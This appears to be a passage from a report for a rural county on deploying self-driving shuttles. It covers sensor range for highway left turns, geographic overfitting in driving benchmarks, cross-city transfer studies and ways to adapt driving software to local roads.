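Here *v* is speed, *t* is the delay before braking and *a* is the deceleration. With half a second of delay and ordinary firm braking of 3.4 m/s², a van that sees an obstacle at 50 m can stop in time from speeds up to about 38 mph. From 55 mph it needs about 101 m. Loose gravel weakens braking, and at an assumed 2 m/s² the van can stop within 50 m only from speeds below about 30 mph.

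### Turning left onto a 55 mph highway

The hardest manoeuvre on the Iowa loop was the left turn from Vine Avenue onto Highway 22, where the shuttle had to stop and give way to 55 mph traffic from both directions. Over five phases it completed the turn under automation in 19 of 71 attempts, including 10 of 20 in the last phase. Carney (2024), in *Phase 3 (Urban Driving)*, attributes the failures to the speed of the traffic and the limited range of the lidar.

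The range a vehicle needs depends on the gap it waits for:

detection distance = speed of approaching traffic × gap needed

American road designers allow 7.5 seconds for a car to turn left from a stop onto a two-lane road. At 55 mph (24.6 metres per second), an approaching vehicle covers about 184 m in that time, so the turning car has to detect approaching traffic reliably from at least that far away. A slow, heavy shuttle needs longer. If it takes the 9.5 seconds that designers allow for a medium truck, it has to detect traffic at 234 m, or at about 276 m if the traffic is actually doing 65 mph.

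The 50 m sensor range measured in Ohio is far too short. A car at 55 mph covers that distance in two seconds, and by then a shuttle that has started to turn is across the lane. With a 50 m range, a 7.5-second gap is safe only where cross traffic moves at about 15 mph or slower. The Iowa shuttle's sensors may have had a somewhat longer range, since the two teams mounted and tuned their sensors separately, but the observed failures fit the explanation that the range was too short.

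The shuttle completed half the turns in the last phase partly because the road is often empty. If vehicles arrive at random at a rate of *q* per second, the chance that none arrives within *t* seconds is *e*^(−*qt*). On a highway carrying 300 vehicles an hour in both directions, a vehicle that could not detect traffic would still find a clear 7.5-second gap about 54% of the time, or 81% with 100 vehicles an hour. A company could therefore report a high completion rate from a quiet junction without having shown that its system can detect approaching vehicles. The county should ask for results only from turns made with a vehicle approaching, and for the distance at which the system first detected that vehicle.

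The safety drivers also affected the results. In the January 2023 phase, the shuttle completed none of its ten attempts because the safety driver did not feel comfortable letting it handle the junction alone (Carney, 2024, *Phase 5 (Connected Vehicles) Evaluation Report*). The later rise to 10 of 20 may partly reflect drivers' greater willingness to let it do so.

Before the gravel phase, the team cut the shuttle's maximum throttle setting from 0.6 to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, to stop it accelerating so sharply between traffic lights. This made the ride smoother, but it may also have made the turn harder, because a shuttle that accelerates more slowly needs a longer gap in traffic.

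### Which limits still apply

Many of the faults in these trials came from the research software. The version of Apollo they used had a hard-coded top speed of about 50 mph, which the Iowa team later raised. It could not reverse, and it treated a flashing yellow light as a sign that red was coming. At roadworks near Riverside, a temporary signal sent traffic through one lane at a time, and the shuttle could not follow because its map did not allow it into the oncoming lane. It also could not bring itself to a minimal risk condition when something failed.

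Commercial robotaxis may not share these faults. Safety drivers in the last Iowa phase stepped in about 270 times per 1,000 automated miles, while Waymo's vehicles in California stopped for remote assistance 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. These figures count different events on very different roads, and a cautious safety driver steps in more readily than a robotaxi requests help. But the difference is large enough that the Iowa totals are a poor guide to how a newer system would perform.

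The 184 m requirement follows from the speed of the traffic and the time a vehicle needs to pull out, so better software can reduce it only a little, for example by reacting sooner. A system can meet it with longer-range sensors, and lidars that reach more than 200 m are on the market. But no sensor on the vehicle can detect a car behind a hill. If the highway comes over a crest 120 m from the junction, a car approaching at 55 mph appears only 4.9 seconds before it arrives. Human drivers have the same problem, and they deal with it by pulling out quickly and relying on the other driver to brake.

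Ice and dust are partly a physical problem because they block or scatter laser light. Both trials in Iowa's dust went badly. The shuttle braked hard for its own dust in a practice drive, and in the last phase it swerved slightly and braked for a cloud behind a tractor. A developer can heat and clean the sensors and add radar, which penetrates dust much better. The designers alone determine whether a vehicle detects that it has lost part of its view. The county can check this without special equipment by covering one sensor on a closed road and watching what the vehicle does.

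### What has changed since the trials

Developers have made their clearest progress on snow. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes tens of thousands of miles driven in snow, in places such as upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Its newer cars have heating elements and an automatic cleaning system for their sensors, which address the problem the Iowa shuttle had in freezing rain. The software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road. When it detects less grip, it slows the car and accelerates and brakes more gently. The company also tests on closed tracks and in simulation.

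This makes winter service in a city more plausible than it was in 2022, but the account comes from the company and contains no failure rates. Waymo's Denver service is in its first winter, so there is little evidence yet from everyday operation there in snow. Even a good winter in Denver would not settle whether the cars can drive the county's gravel roads, where snow left unploughed all day may hide the edges and ditches. Waymo says it will set guidelines for when its cars operate, based on local conditions. The county should ask what those guidelines would be on its own roads and how many days a year the service would stop, since a resident with a weekly clinic appointment needs to know that beforehand.

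Progress on unpaved roads is harder to judge from published results. Cars that drive without detailed maps could in principle follow an unmapped gravel road, but they would still have to handle oncoming traffic. A developer that says its system can do this should show a good number of encounters with other vehicles on gravel, including some on bends and in the wet, because driving on empty gravel roads gives little evidence of how the system handles traffic.

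In *A Review of Physical and Digital Infrastructure Standards and Guidelines*, Zakaria, Getahun and colleagues (2026) examined guidance on signs, signals, markings, communications, sensing and mapping for automated vehicles, and found it poorly matched to rural conditions. A county that follows such guidance closely could therefore spend money on the wrong improvements. For example, repainting lane markings on 200 miles of road would not have helped the Iowa shuttle, which did not use them.

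The comparison table is a better guide to spending. In the clinic example, the left turn affects half of all trips but takes up almost none of the distance, so improving one junction could matter more than painting many miles of road. The county might cut back a hedge that hides the highway, lower the speed limit near the junction, or ask the company to have its vehicles turn right and come back from a safer place. Before relying on a lower limit, the county should check that traffic slows down, because a new sign may not be enough. Some of these changes would also help people who already drive there, so the county could make them without waiting for the company.

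## Measuring how much performance falls in places the system has not seen

The county can use the comparison table to see where the company lacks evidence, but not how badly the system would do there. Measuring that requires a test on roads that played no part in the system's training. Developers usually test driving software on recordings they kept out of training, but software can do well on such a test for the wrong reason.

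### How an ordinary test set hides the problem

Suppose a company's cars record 1,000 drives in a city, and engineers train the software on 800 of them and test it on the other 200. The cars repeatedly took the same streets, so most junctions in the test drives also appear in the training drives. The software may do well at those junctions partly because it has memorized their layout, which is no help on a county road that nobody has recorded. A geographic split avoids this problem by dividing the data by location, so that no test location appears in the training set.

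NAVSIM is a widely used benchmark of recorded drives in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of its test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene.

In each NAVSIM scene, a model receives sensor data from a single moment and plans the next four seconds of driving. A program compares the plan with the recorded road and traffic and scores it from 0 to 100 based on progress, comfort and how close the car comes to a collision. A plan that hits something or leaves the road can score zero.

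The researchers assigned whole areas of each city to training, validation or testing, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. Every set included areas from all four cities, so the test covered new neighbourhoods but not new cities. They trained each of four models once on the usual split and once on the geographic split, then scored both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on. But the version trained on the usual split had often seen other drives through the same places, and in 6,769 of the scenes one of those drives had passed within 5 m in the same direction.

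| Model | Sensors | Score, usual split | Score, geographic split | Complete failures, usual split | Complete failures, geographic split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% | 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% | 15.1% |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP | None | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% | 30.1% |

The three models with sensors lost between 3.4 and 6.1 points. Ego-MLP, which plans only from the car's own speed and recent movement, lost 1.5. It cannot recognize a place, so its loss gives a rough idea of how much the two training sets differed in other ways. Subtracting 1.5 from the other models' losses leaves about 2 to 5 points due to unfamiliar streets.

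The pattern of losses is stronger evidence. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points on streets covered by the usual version's training drives, and only 0.7 points elsewhere. The usual version was therefore better only at driving on streets it had trained on. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also draw a map of their surroundings, and the usual versions drew the road outside the cameras' view almost as accurately as the road inside it. They could only have learned the layout of the road outside the cameras' view from earlier drives.

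Average scores understate the drop in performance. DrivoR's average fell by less than 4%, but its complete failures, scenes with a score of zero, doubled. In the remaining scenes, its average barely moved, from 95.7 to 95.0. DiffusionDrive's failures also nearly doubled, and the largest cause of its lower score was leaving the road by more than half a metre. This is a concern for rural counties, where most road deaths already involve a vehicle leaving its lane or the road.

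Scoring each version on its own test set would have hidden most of this drop. When Poh and colleagues also scored the models this way, the three with sensors appeared to lose only 0.3 to 2.1 points, and Ego-MLP appeared to improve by 2.3. The two test sets contained different scenes, and the geographic one was probably easier.

### A disagreement about Pittsburgh

In a second experiment, the same researchers removed every Pittsburgh scene from the usual training set. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser then lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh's test scenes and less than one point in the other cities. Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

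Pittsburgh seems to be an unusually hard place to drive without local training. In the first experiment, DiffusionDrive had already lost about 14 points on the Pittsburgh scenes, even though the geographic training set included other parts of the city. The results therefore may not mean that a new city generally reduces performance roughly twice as much as a new neighbourhood.

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) removed Pittsburgh from the training data, and DrivoR's score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7. They also removed two towns from the training data for a driving simulator, and the score in those towns went from 61.0 to 61.2. They concluded that memorized locations were unlikely to be the main reason for the model's performance.

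The two experiments used different scenes. The earlier team used a newer version of NAVSIM with two stages and a stricter score. The first stage uses recorded scenes. The second re-renders the street from positions off the recorded path, and the model has to plan from there. A memorized route may be less useful from a position that no training car occupied.

The two teams also used different models. The earlier team tested only DrivoR. In Poh and colleagues' first experiment, DrivoR had the smallest loss of the three models with sensors, but they left it out of their Pittsburgh experiment. Their two models lost 19 and 16 points on the recorded stage of the newer benchmark alone. The stricter score therefore cannot explain the disagreement by itself, but the re-rendered scenes, the choice of model or both might. Running all three models on both kinds of scene, with and without Pittsburgh,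 would probably show which.

There is good evidence so far that scores on recorded scenes overstate how well these models plan in new places. Three models showed the loss on identical scenes, and it appeared again in two of them when the researchers repeated the training. It is much less clear whether the loss carries over to actual driving. The simulator result gives some hope, but the simulator's towns probably share the same stock of cars, signs and road markings, while the county and Phoenix do not.

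*Driving on Memory* also tested DrivoR without its camera images, giving it stored data from earlier drives past the same spot instead. It scored 91.1 on the original NAVSIM, compared with 93.7 with its cameras and 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. A model can therefore score very well on that test without detecting any of the traffic around it. On longer simulated routes, where other vehicles cut in or blocked the way, DrivoR scored 34.7 without cameras and 61.0 with them. The county should look for tests in which other traffic forces the car to respond, such as a left turn with a vehicle approaching.

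### What changes between cities and countries

Software can score lower in a new place because it wasn't trained for that place, or because the place is harder for any software. Many tests cannot separate these two causes. Milestone Systems' *What happens when traffic AI model meets a new city?* (2026) reports on a contest in which teams trained software to find road users in images from fixed traffic cameras. The training images came from an American city, and the test images came from that city and a European one. In a reference test, accuracy was 43% lower in the European city, and 55% lower for small objects such as distant pedestrians and cyclists.

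The page gives no result for a model trained in the European city, so part of the drop may come from lower cameras or busier streets, which would also hurt a local model's performance. Milestone organized the contest and sells access to local training data, so it has a commercial interest in a large drop. However, the contest made it hard to tune a model to the answers. *DRAFE* (2026), a paper on a method for the contest, explains that the 14,868 test images were hidden and that participants could not download the challenge images.

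Results can also vary widely within the new city. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports results for a planner trained only in Boston and tested in three districts of Singapore. Its planned path was off by an average of 0.61 m in Boston and by 1.06 to 1.32 m in Singapore. Its collision rate was 0.01% in Boston, 0.10% in Queenstown and 0.51% in Holland Village, so a single figure for Singapore would have hidden a fivefold difference between two districts. The Boston results probably overstate the planner's performance, because the standard split of the nuScenes dataset used here has about as much overlap as NAVSIM's.

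Singapore also drives on the left. *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues, 2026) studies zero-shot transfer by testing models only in cities left out of their training data. Models whose image-processing part had learned from human-labelled photographs lost a lot of performance, particularly where driving conventions changed. The loss was smaller when that part had learned from unlabelled images. The size of the loss therefore depends on the software as well as the place, so the county can't use a figure from another company's system.

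#### Car sizes in Germany and the United States

In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020), Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a lidar-based car detector on recordings from around Karlsruhe and tested it on Waymo's recordings from Phoenix, San Francisco and Mountain View. It scored 11.9 out of 100 for three-dimensional accuracy on the cars that were easiest to detect. The same kind of detector scored 85.3 when trained on the American recordings, so the American streets were not too difficult for it.

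The German-trained detector had found most of the cars but drawn boxes of the wrong size around them. The test counted a car as detected only when the predicted box and the true box overlapped by more than 70%:

overlap = shared volume / combined volume

Suppose the detector draws a box 4 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m high inside a pickup that measures 5.3 m by 2 m by 1.9 m. The shared volume is 10.8 m³ and the combined volume is 20.1 m³. The overlap is 54%, so the test counts the pickup as missed.

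When the researchers replaced each predicted car size with the true one, the detector's accuracy rose from 11.9 to 77.1. True sizes are not available on the road, so they also resized the cars in the German recordings to match the American average and trained the detector further on the result. This raised accuracy to 53.3 without any labelled American scenes. Adding the average size difference to every predicted box raised it only to 16.2. Some of the remaining gap may come from the equipment, because the American recordings had more laser points per car.

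The accuracy of 11.9 was mostly due to a wrong assumption about size, though a score that low could be mistaken for a near-total failure to detect objects. The detectors are old, but newer ones could be misdiagnosed in the same way. The researchers suggest taking average sizes from vehicle offices or sales data. The county could do that for cars, but it would have to measure the wide implements that tractors tow.

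#### Describing a scene and choosing what to do

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared several abilities in *ScenePilot-4K*. They trained a small vision-language model, which answers questions about images, on 200,000 samples from Chinese driving videos. They tested it on 100,000 samples from each of four other groups: Europe; the United States; Japan and Korea; and all remaining countries.

| Test region | Scene description (out of 100) | Type of road user correct | Driving action correct |
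|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 92.6 | 83.4% | 12.7% |
| Japan and Korea | 92.5 | 83.8% | 12.8% |
| United States | 92.7 | 83.2% | 11.7% |
| Other countries | 92.0 | 83.1% | 12.7% |

The model described foreign scenes well and usually identified the road users in them, but it was poor at choosing the driving action. A version trained on many countries chose the right action 29.5% of the time on a mixed test set, which is still low but more than double the first model's rate. The difficulty in choosing actions fits the earlier example of meeting a car in the middle of a gravel road, where the right response depends on local custom.

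The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers don't give the Chinese-trained model's score in China, so we can't tell how much its performance fell abroad. Its total planning score, which also covers the predicted path, was 57 to 63 in the four regions, higher than the mixed-country version's 51. A larger AI model of the same family wrote the scene descriptions used as correct answers, so a high score partly measures how closely the two models agree. At most, the county can conclude that a good description of its roads, for instance in a demonstration, is not evidence that the software would drive well on them.

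### Places that rarely appear in the data

Most driving datasets come from rich countries, and some places have hardly enough images for a test. In *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation*, Nair, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested models trained to outline road users in street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries. They used about 11,300 images from six continents, but had to group the results by continent because countries such as Uganda and Mozambique had only one image each.

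The models did almost as well with people and cars in Africa as in Europe, but much worse with buses. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, one model's outlines of buses overlapped the true shapes by an average of 0.43 in Europe and 0.17 in Africa. Many African buses are minibuses, which the model labelled as cars. When the researchers merged cars, buses and trucks into one class, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.54 in Europe and 0.52 in Africa, because the model had detected the minibuses and outlined them about as well as European buses.

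Mislabelling a vehicle is less serious than missing it, because the car can still avoid it, but the wrong label can cause problems. Passengers may step out from behind a minibus anywhere along the road, and a system that labels it as a parked car may not allow for this. The models also misclassified thin-wheeled motorcycles in Africa and Asia as bicycles, so a planner may underestimate a motorcycle's speed and pull out in front of it.

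There is less evidence from Central Asia. In *Domain Generalization in Autonomous Driving*, Alimov and Meiramkhanov (2024) tested three ready-made detectors on dashcam images from Almaty, Kazakhstan, without retraining them. Their average F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall with missed objects and false alarms, were 0.46, 0.53 and 0.67. The best detector scored 0.90 on one stretch of video and 0.52 on another, so its performance depended heavily on conditions within the city.

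The dataset has only 1,844 images, all from a single car, and there is no matching score from a familiar city. The first and fourth video sequences also have identical results to three decimal places, as do the second and fifth, so there may be only three independent results. A ministry in the region could use the study as a reason to run a better test, but not to estimate that test's results.

### A geographic test for the county

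The county should ask for separate results from familiar and unfamiliar roads. The Iowa shuttle's high automated share, for example, came from a familiar road. The company may object that its cars would never drive on unfamiliar roads, because it maps and records an area before opening there. Memorized layouts do help passengers if the service runs only on recorded roads, but they can be wrong after a flood or a week of roadworks.

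The county has to hold out whole places to test the system on unfamiliar roads. It could choose a farming valley, a small town and a stretch of highway, and ask the company to keep its recording cars out of them until the test. In NAVSIM, an earlier training drive no longer helped when it was more than about 5 m away, so even a parallel road might be enough. A separate valley is a more reliable choice, because roads close together often have the same surface, hedges and traffic. The county should also keep the exact test routes to itself.

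Next, the company can run its current software and a second version, trained on other roads in the county, on the same recordings from the held-out places. The second version must not be trained on the test roads, because memorizing them would inflate its score. The improvement shows how much of the problem was unfamiliarity. The remaining failures are more likely to come from the difficulty of the roads or from the sensors, which more training can't improve. *CityGen* (2026) uses a similar design, comparing a model trained in Singapore with one trained on data from both Singapore and Boston, and testing both in Boston.

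If the company has no local recordings, it can retrain the software without data from one of the cities it already serves, then test it on that city. This takes computing time but no new driving. The result would probably overstate how well the software would perform in the county, because two American cities resemble each other more than either resembles a gravel road. The county also needs to know whether an adapted or unadapted version produced any score it receives, because *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) found that adapted versions clearly beat unadapted ones in both Boston and Pittsburgh.

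The company should also **report severe failures separately from the average**, because a smooth ride in 95 scenes shouldn't offset a head-on collision in another. The report should count collisions, road exits and undetected people, and include video of each, because scores can make some failures look more serious than they were. In one narrow Pittsburgh street, a plan scored zero for drifting a few decimetres too far left. That drift might be harmless where the road has a wide verge, but it could be fatal beside a ditch.

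Finally, the company should **split the results by road and by type of road user**. Suppose the software fails in 9 of 900 scenes on pavement and in 8 of 100 on gravel. The overall failure rate is 1.7%, but the rate is 1% on pavement and 8% on gravel. Every trip to the clinic includes gravel, so every passenger would be exposed to the higher rate. The test should deliberately include more gravel, tractors and animals than an average drive, because a proportional sample would contain too few of them to measure how often the software fails around them. The county can then weight the results by how often its own trips include each condition.

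Merging classes of road users, as Nair and colleagues did, is an easy extra check. If the software scores badly on combine harvesters but well on the merged class "large vehicles", it is detecting them but misnaming them. If both scores are bad, it may not be detecting them at all, and self-driving cars should not yet drive among them.

### Why a lower score is not a crash rate

Nearly all the models in these studies are research software that has never carried a passenger, and the researchers scored them on recordings or in simulation. After training on the geographic split, DrivoR failed completely in 5.5% of four-second scenes, which works out to a crash or a road exit about every 73 seconds. The rate on real roads would probably be lower, because the benchmark deliberately leaves out easy scenes. The other vehicles in the benchmark also follow their recorded paths whatever the model plans,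 whereas real drivers brake for a car in their way, and a real car revises its plan many times in four seconds.

Better scores on recordings don't guarantee better driving either. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *To Route or to Adapt?*, trained a planner further on three cities and tested it in a city they had left out. Its plans strayed less to the side on recorded scenes, but it drove worse in closed-loop simulation, where each action affects what happens next. Two other methods scored well on recordings by planning to stay almost still, or by producing much the same path in every scene. The county should ask for closed-loop results alongside scores from recordings, and check that the car still makes reasonable progress.

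Commercial systems may lose less performance than these models, since companies such as Waymo have far more driving data and more sensors. But they may lose more on gravel, which none of these studies tested separately. The county can use the geographic test to decide where to put a safety driver first and which conditions to exclude for now. It still needs supervised driving on its own roads to find out how often the system would have problems there.

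## Adapting a system when local data are scarce

The county may still be able to deploy the cars after a poor result on the geographic test. The company can record some driving on local roads and train the software on it, or train it in a simulator built from the local map. It can also add more kinds of places to the original training data. Or the county can narrow the operational design domain (ODD), so that the cars run only in conditions they already handle.

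Local recordings suit a county where the software gets local habits wrong, because someone can film the right behaviour now. A simulator suits a place with a good map and few recordings. More varied training data suits a developer that plans to sell in many places and can wait for a new version. A narrower operational design domain (ODD) suits a county that wants a service soon and can do without it on the hardest roads and days.

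### Recording local driving

The best-known figures on how little local data might be enough to adapt a system come from Wayve, a British company developing cars that drive without detailed maps. Its software is one large model that turns sensor data into driving decisions, so engineers adapt it mainly by training it on more examples.

Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US* reproduces the company's March 2025 announcement. According to Wayve, its software was "approaching" its British performance in cities and on highways after the company collected 500 hours of American driving data over eight weeks. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports that the model performed poorly when first brought from Britain, but improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data and 40-fold after all 500. It had to learn to drive on the right and handle four-way stops,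 right turns on red and short on-ramps.

None of these multiples has a unit. If the measure were miles between interventions, which is a guess, a 40-fold improvement could mean going from 1 mile to 40 or from 100 miles to 4,000. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* describes the measure behind the company's later Japanese results as an internal metric, and Wayve's announcements don't define that metric. Outsiders therefore can't check the American claim or compare it with another company's. A human also supervised the driving. Telematics Wire's *Wayve opens office in San Francisco and to start testing ADAS* (2024) says the American programme tested driver assistance, which leaves the driver responsible.

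The Japanese figures also need careful interpretation. EVMagz reports that Wayve's performance in Japan doubled within a month, with local recordings making up only 1% of the data. Within three months Wayve had a global model with 2% Japanese data. The company put the resulting gains at up to 150% in Britain, 190% in Germany, 210% in America and 275% in Japan. A small share can still be a lot of driving, since 1% of 100,000 hours would be 1,000 hours. Japanese data are also unlikely to explain most of the gain in Britain. A 275% gain means 3.75 times the old performance, and a 150% gain means 2.5 times. If the British figure reflects the model's general improvement, the additional improvement specific to Japan is only a factor of 1.5. This crude calculation suggests that much of the gain in Japan came from a better general model.

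Wayve has also driven in places where it had no local data. *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes the company's tour of 90 cities in 90 days with a single model. The tour included over 10,000 hours of supervised driving, some of it on tractor trails in rural Italy. About 14% of the cities were absent from the training data, and another 47% appeared only in sparse data from partners. The company does not report how often the safety drivers took over.

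A place described as absent from the training data can still be close to places where data were collected. *Driving Change* (Fabris, 2025), a presentation by a Wayve vice-president, lists Minato in Japan as a city with no data. Minato is a central ward of Tokyo, a city where Wayve had a fleet collecting data, so it was a new neighbourhood rather than a new city. A later announcement, published by Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, gives a total of more than 500 cities driven "zero-shot", but uses the term to mean only that Wayve did no tuning for each city beforehand. The stricter definition of zero-shot transfer would exclude any city with even sparse training data.

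Still, one model has driven in hundreds of cities, which makes a few hundred hours of local driving a reasonable first target for the county. At an average of 30 mph, 500 hours is 15,000 miles. At the encounter rates assumed for the clinic trip, the recordings would include about 750 slow tractors and 75 deer or cattle. If a tenth of the distance were on gravel, with an oncoming vehicle every 20 miles, they would also include 75 encounters with oncoming vehicles on gravel. Eight weeks of driving in summer would include no snow, so the county should ask the company to spread the hours over the year. It should also ask the company to spend more of them on gravel than an ordinary driver would.

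The county should also have local people do the driving. The company's own staff, who have just come from Phoenix, may keep to the edge of a gravel road just as the software does, and a model trained to imitate them would learn the wrong habit even on local roads.

### Practising on a local map

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, by researchers at Oxford, Delft and New York University, presents NOMAD, a method that replaces local recordings with practice in simulation. The main experiment moved a driving policy from Boston to Singapore. A driving policy is software that chooses the next movement based on the current situation.

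The researchers first trained the policy to imitate recorded drivers in Boston, using 3,200 nine-second scenes, or about eight hours in all.

Next, a simple program used a lane-level map of part of Singapore to place vehicles on lanes at random. It gave each vehicle a starting speed based on the local limit and a destination further along the road. This produced 25,600 starting situations, which contained no information about how people in Singapore steer or give way.

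Then copies of the Boston policy drove all the moving vehicles at once and learned by trial and error, a method called self-play. A vehicle gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Vehicles in Singapore start and finish in left-hand lanes, so one that kept drifting to the right, as in Boston, would tend to lose points until it stopped drifting.

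With only those rewards, the software could learn to arrive by driving in ways no person would. The researchers therefore added a penalty for drifting from the original policy. In simplified form, training maximizes

reward − *λ* × *D*, where *D* = Σ *p*₀(*a*) ln[*p*₀(*a*) / *p*(*a*)]

Here *p*₀(*a*) is the chance that the Boston policy would take action *a*, *p*(*a*) is the chance that the adapted policy takes it, and *λ* is the weight of the penalty, which was set to 0.08. Suppose the Boston policy slows down for a certain kind of junction 80% of the time and otherwise carries on. If the adapted policy slows down 40% of the time, *D* is about 0.33. If it slows down only 1% of the time, *D* is about 3.2, nearly ten times as much. The software can therefore take a usual action less often with a fairly small penalty, but it will almost stop taking that action only if there is a strong reason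 to.

The share of vehicles that reached their destination in Singapore rose from 42% to over 90%. The researchers also ran the transfer in the other direction:

| Result in simulation | Boston to Singapore, before | After NOMAD | Singapore to Boston, before | After NOMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and left the road | 36.0% | 0.9% | 26.9% | 2.4% |
| Failed and collided | 3.9% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 2.6% |
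| Only ran out of time | 20.5% | 6.5% | 33.3% | 9.7% |
| All failures | 57.7% | 7.7% | 63.3% | 13.6% |

Some vehicles both left the road and collided, so they count in two rows. Most of the gain in Singapore came from vehicles leaving the road less often, which was also the type of failure that increased most for one of the planners tested on unfamiliar streets.

A policy that imitated 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore succeeded only 55% of the time. One trained with both the recordings and self-play did slightly better than NOMAD, so the recordings added little to self-play. The same amount of self-play on Boston's map helped much less in Singapore, which suggests that the local map matters and not just the extra training. The self-play took the equivalent of three days on a single data-centre chip.

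These percentages measure something narrower than safe driving. A vehicle succeeds if it comes within 2 m of its destination in nine seconds, so one that hits something on the way can still count as a success. Even the 0.7% of scenes that combined a failure with a collision amounts to about one collision every 20 minutes. Copies of the same policy also drove the other vehicles in the main test, and a policy can coordinate more easily with copies of itself than with unfamiliar drivers.

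A rural county would have trouble supplying the lane-level maps that the method needs. The researchers describe these maps as common and inexpensive to collect, which is true of many city centres, but an ordinary digital map shows a gravel road as a single line, with no width, edges or lanes. Someone would have to decide where the lanes run, and a wrong choice would train the vehicle to drive in the wrong place. Had the Iowa shuttle trained in a simulator on its team's original map, it would have practised driving along the soft edge. The researchers also list unmapped parking and access areas among the places that training may cover badly, and the county's equivalents are farmyards and the clinic car park.

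Data on speed limits are also missing. The researchers' map had none, so they used the highest starting speed recorded on each stretch of road. A county without recordings can't do that, and its gravel roads have no posted limits. Traffic density is less of a problem, because the results hardly changed when the researchers' estimate of it was moderately wrong.

The simulated traffic also has to be similar enough to local traffic. Two copies of a driving policy that meet on a narrow gravel road might learn that one of them should stop and wait. This would work every time in the simulator but fail with a farmer who expects both vehicles to keep moving and ease over. The researchers acknowledge that a map alone does not capture local driving customs. Copies of a driving policy also cannot simulate animals on the road, such as cows.

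The simulator itself imposes other limits. It gives the policy the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so training never includes dust, glare or ice on a sensor. It does not model tyre grip, so it also leaves out loose gravel. The policy can observe traffic only within 100 m, but a car turning left onto a 55 mph highway needs to detect traffic at least 184 m away. More practice in this simulator would not give the software the information it needs to make that turn safely.

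For the county, simulation is most useful on paved roads and in small towns, where the layout is new but the driving is ordinary. The county could start by mapping the roads the clinic service would use. Driving 300 miles of road in both directions at 30 mph takes about 20 hours, though turning the recordings into a lane-level map takes much longer. The same drives would also supply the first local recordings, so the county can use both methods.

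### Adding variety to the original data

A developer might avoid much local work by training on a wide enough range of places. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, tested this idea with a model that predicts traffic but does not drive. The model receives the positions, speeds and headings of a car and its 20 nearest neighbours. From the first 30 moments of a scene, it predicts its own internal summary of the next 20. The "surprise score" is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual summaries, so lower is better.

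Jaiswal trained separate versions of a model on nuPlan, on Argoverse 2 and on a mixture of the two. The nuPlan data were recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, while the Argoverse 2 data in this study came from Miami and Austin. Jaiswal then tested the versions on 24,988 other scenes from Argoverse 2.

| Training data | Scenes | Average surprise | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
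| nuPlan only | 63,000 | 0.273 | 3 |
| Mixture | 63,000 | 0.228 | 3 |
| Argoverse 2 only | 200,000 | 0.264 | 1 |
| Mixture | 263,000 | 0.236 | 3 |

With the same number of scenes, the mixture reduced surprise by 16.5%. Jaiswal attributes this to geographic variety, but the comparison has a serious confound. The mixture was a random sample of both datasets combined, and Argoverse 2 supplied about 76% of that pool, so about 48,000 of the 63,000 mixed scenes came from the same dataset and the same two cities as the test. The nuPlan version had no such scenes, and it may have done worse simply because it had never trained on Miami or Austin. Its training data was also already varied, covering four cities on two continents.

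The version trained only on Argoverse 2 is better evidence that variety helps. It had more than three times as many scenes as the small mixture, all from the test cities, and still scored worse. But this was a single run, and its training became unstable, as Jaiswal points out. The scores are also hard to compare, because each version predicts summaries that it produces itself. A version whose summaries lose detail could have a low prediction error on every scene. Even on a common scale, a low prediction error would not show that a car drives well.

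Wayve's results suggest the same thing, though they are open to similar doubts. EV Magazine reports that models trained on British and American data had lower errors in Germany, where they had not been trained, and that Wayve's first drives there went three times better than its first drives in the United States. The variety of the training data may explain this. But Germans drive on the right, as Americans do, so the model had already learned the largest change, switching sides of the road.

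A convincing experiment would train one version of the system on data from two places and another on the same amount of data from twenty, then test both in a place absent from either set, in closed-loop simulation or on the road. For the county's purposes, some of the twenty should be farming areas, because another ten city centres would add new bus shapes and traffic lights but very few gravel roads. The county can't assemble such a dataset alone, but several rural counties could jointly offer a developer recordings of harvesters, cattle and unpaved roads in different seasons. The developer would have a reason to accept if it hoped to sell cars in all those counties.

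### Narrowing the permitted conditions

Narrowing the ODD requires no new data or training, because the company just stops offering the service on certain roads, at certain speeds or in certain weather. This works best for conditions that someone can recognize before a trip begins. The map shows which roads are gravel, and the road department knows when it is sending out the ploughs. Nobody can predict when a vehicle will meet a tractor around a bend, so the county can only make such encounters less frequent, for example by suspending the service during harvest.

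How much a restriction disrupts service depends on the trips people want to make. On the clinic route, excluding snow and ice would cancel about 11% of trips. Avoiding the left turn onto the highway would add a few minutes, and excluding gravel roads would end door-to-door service.

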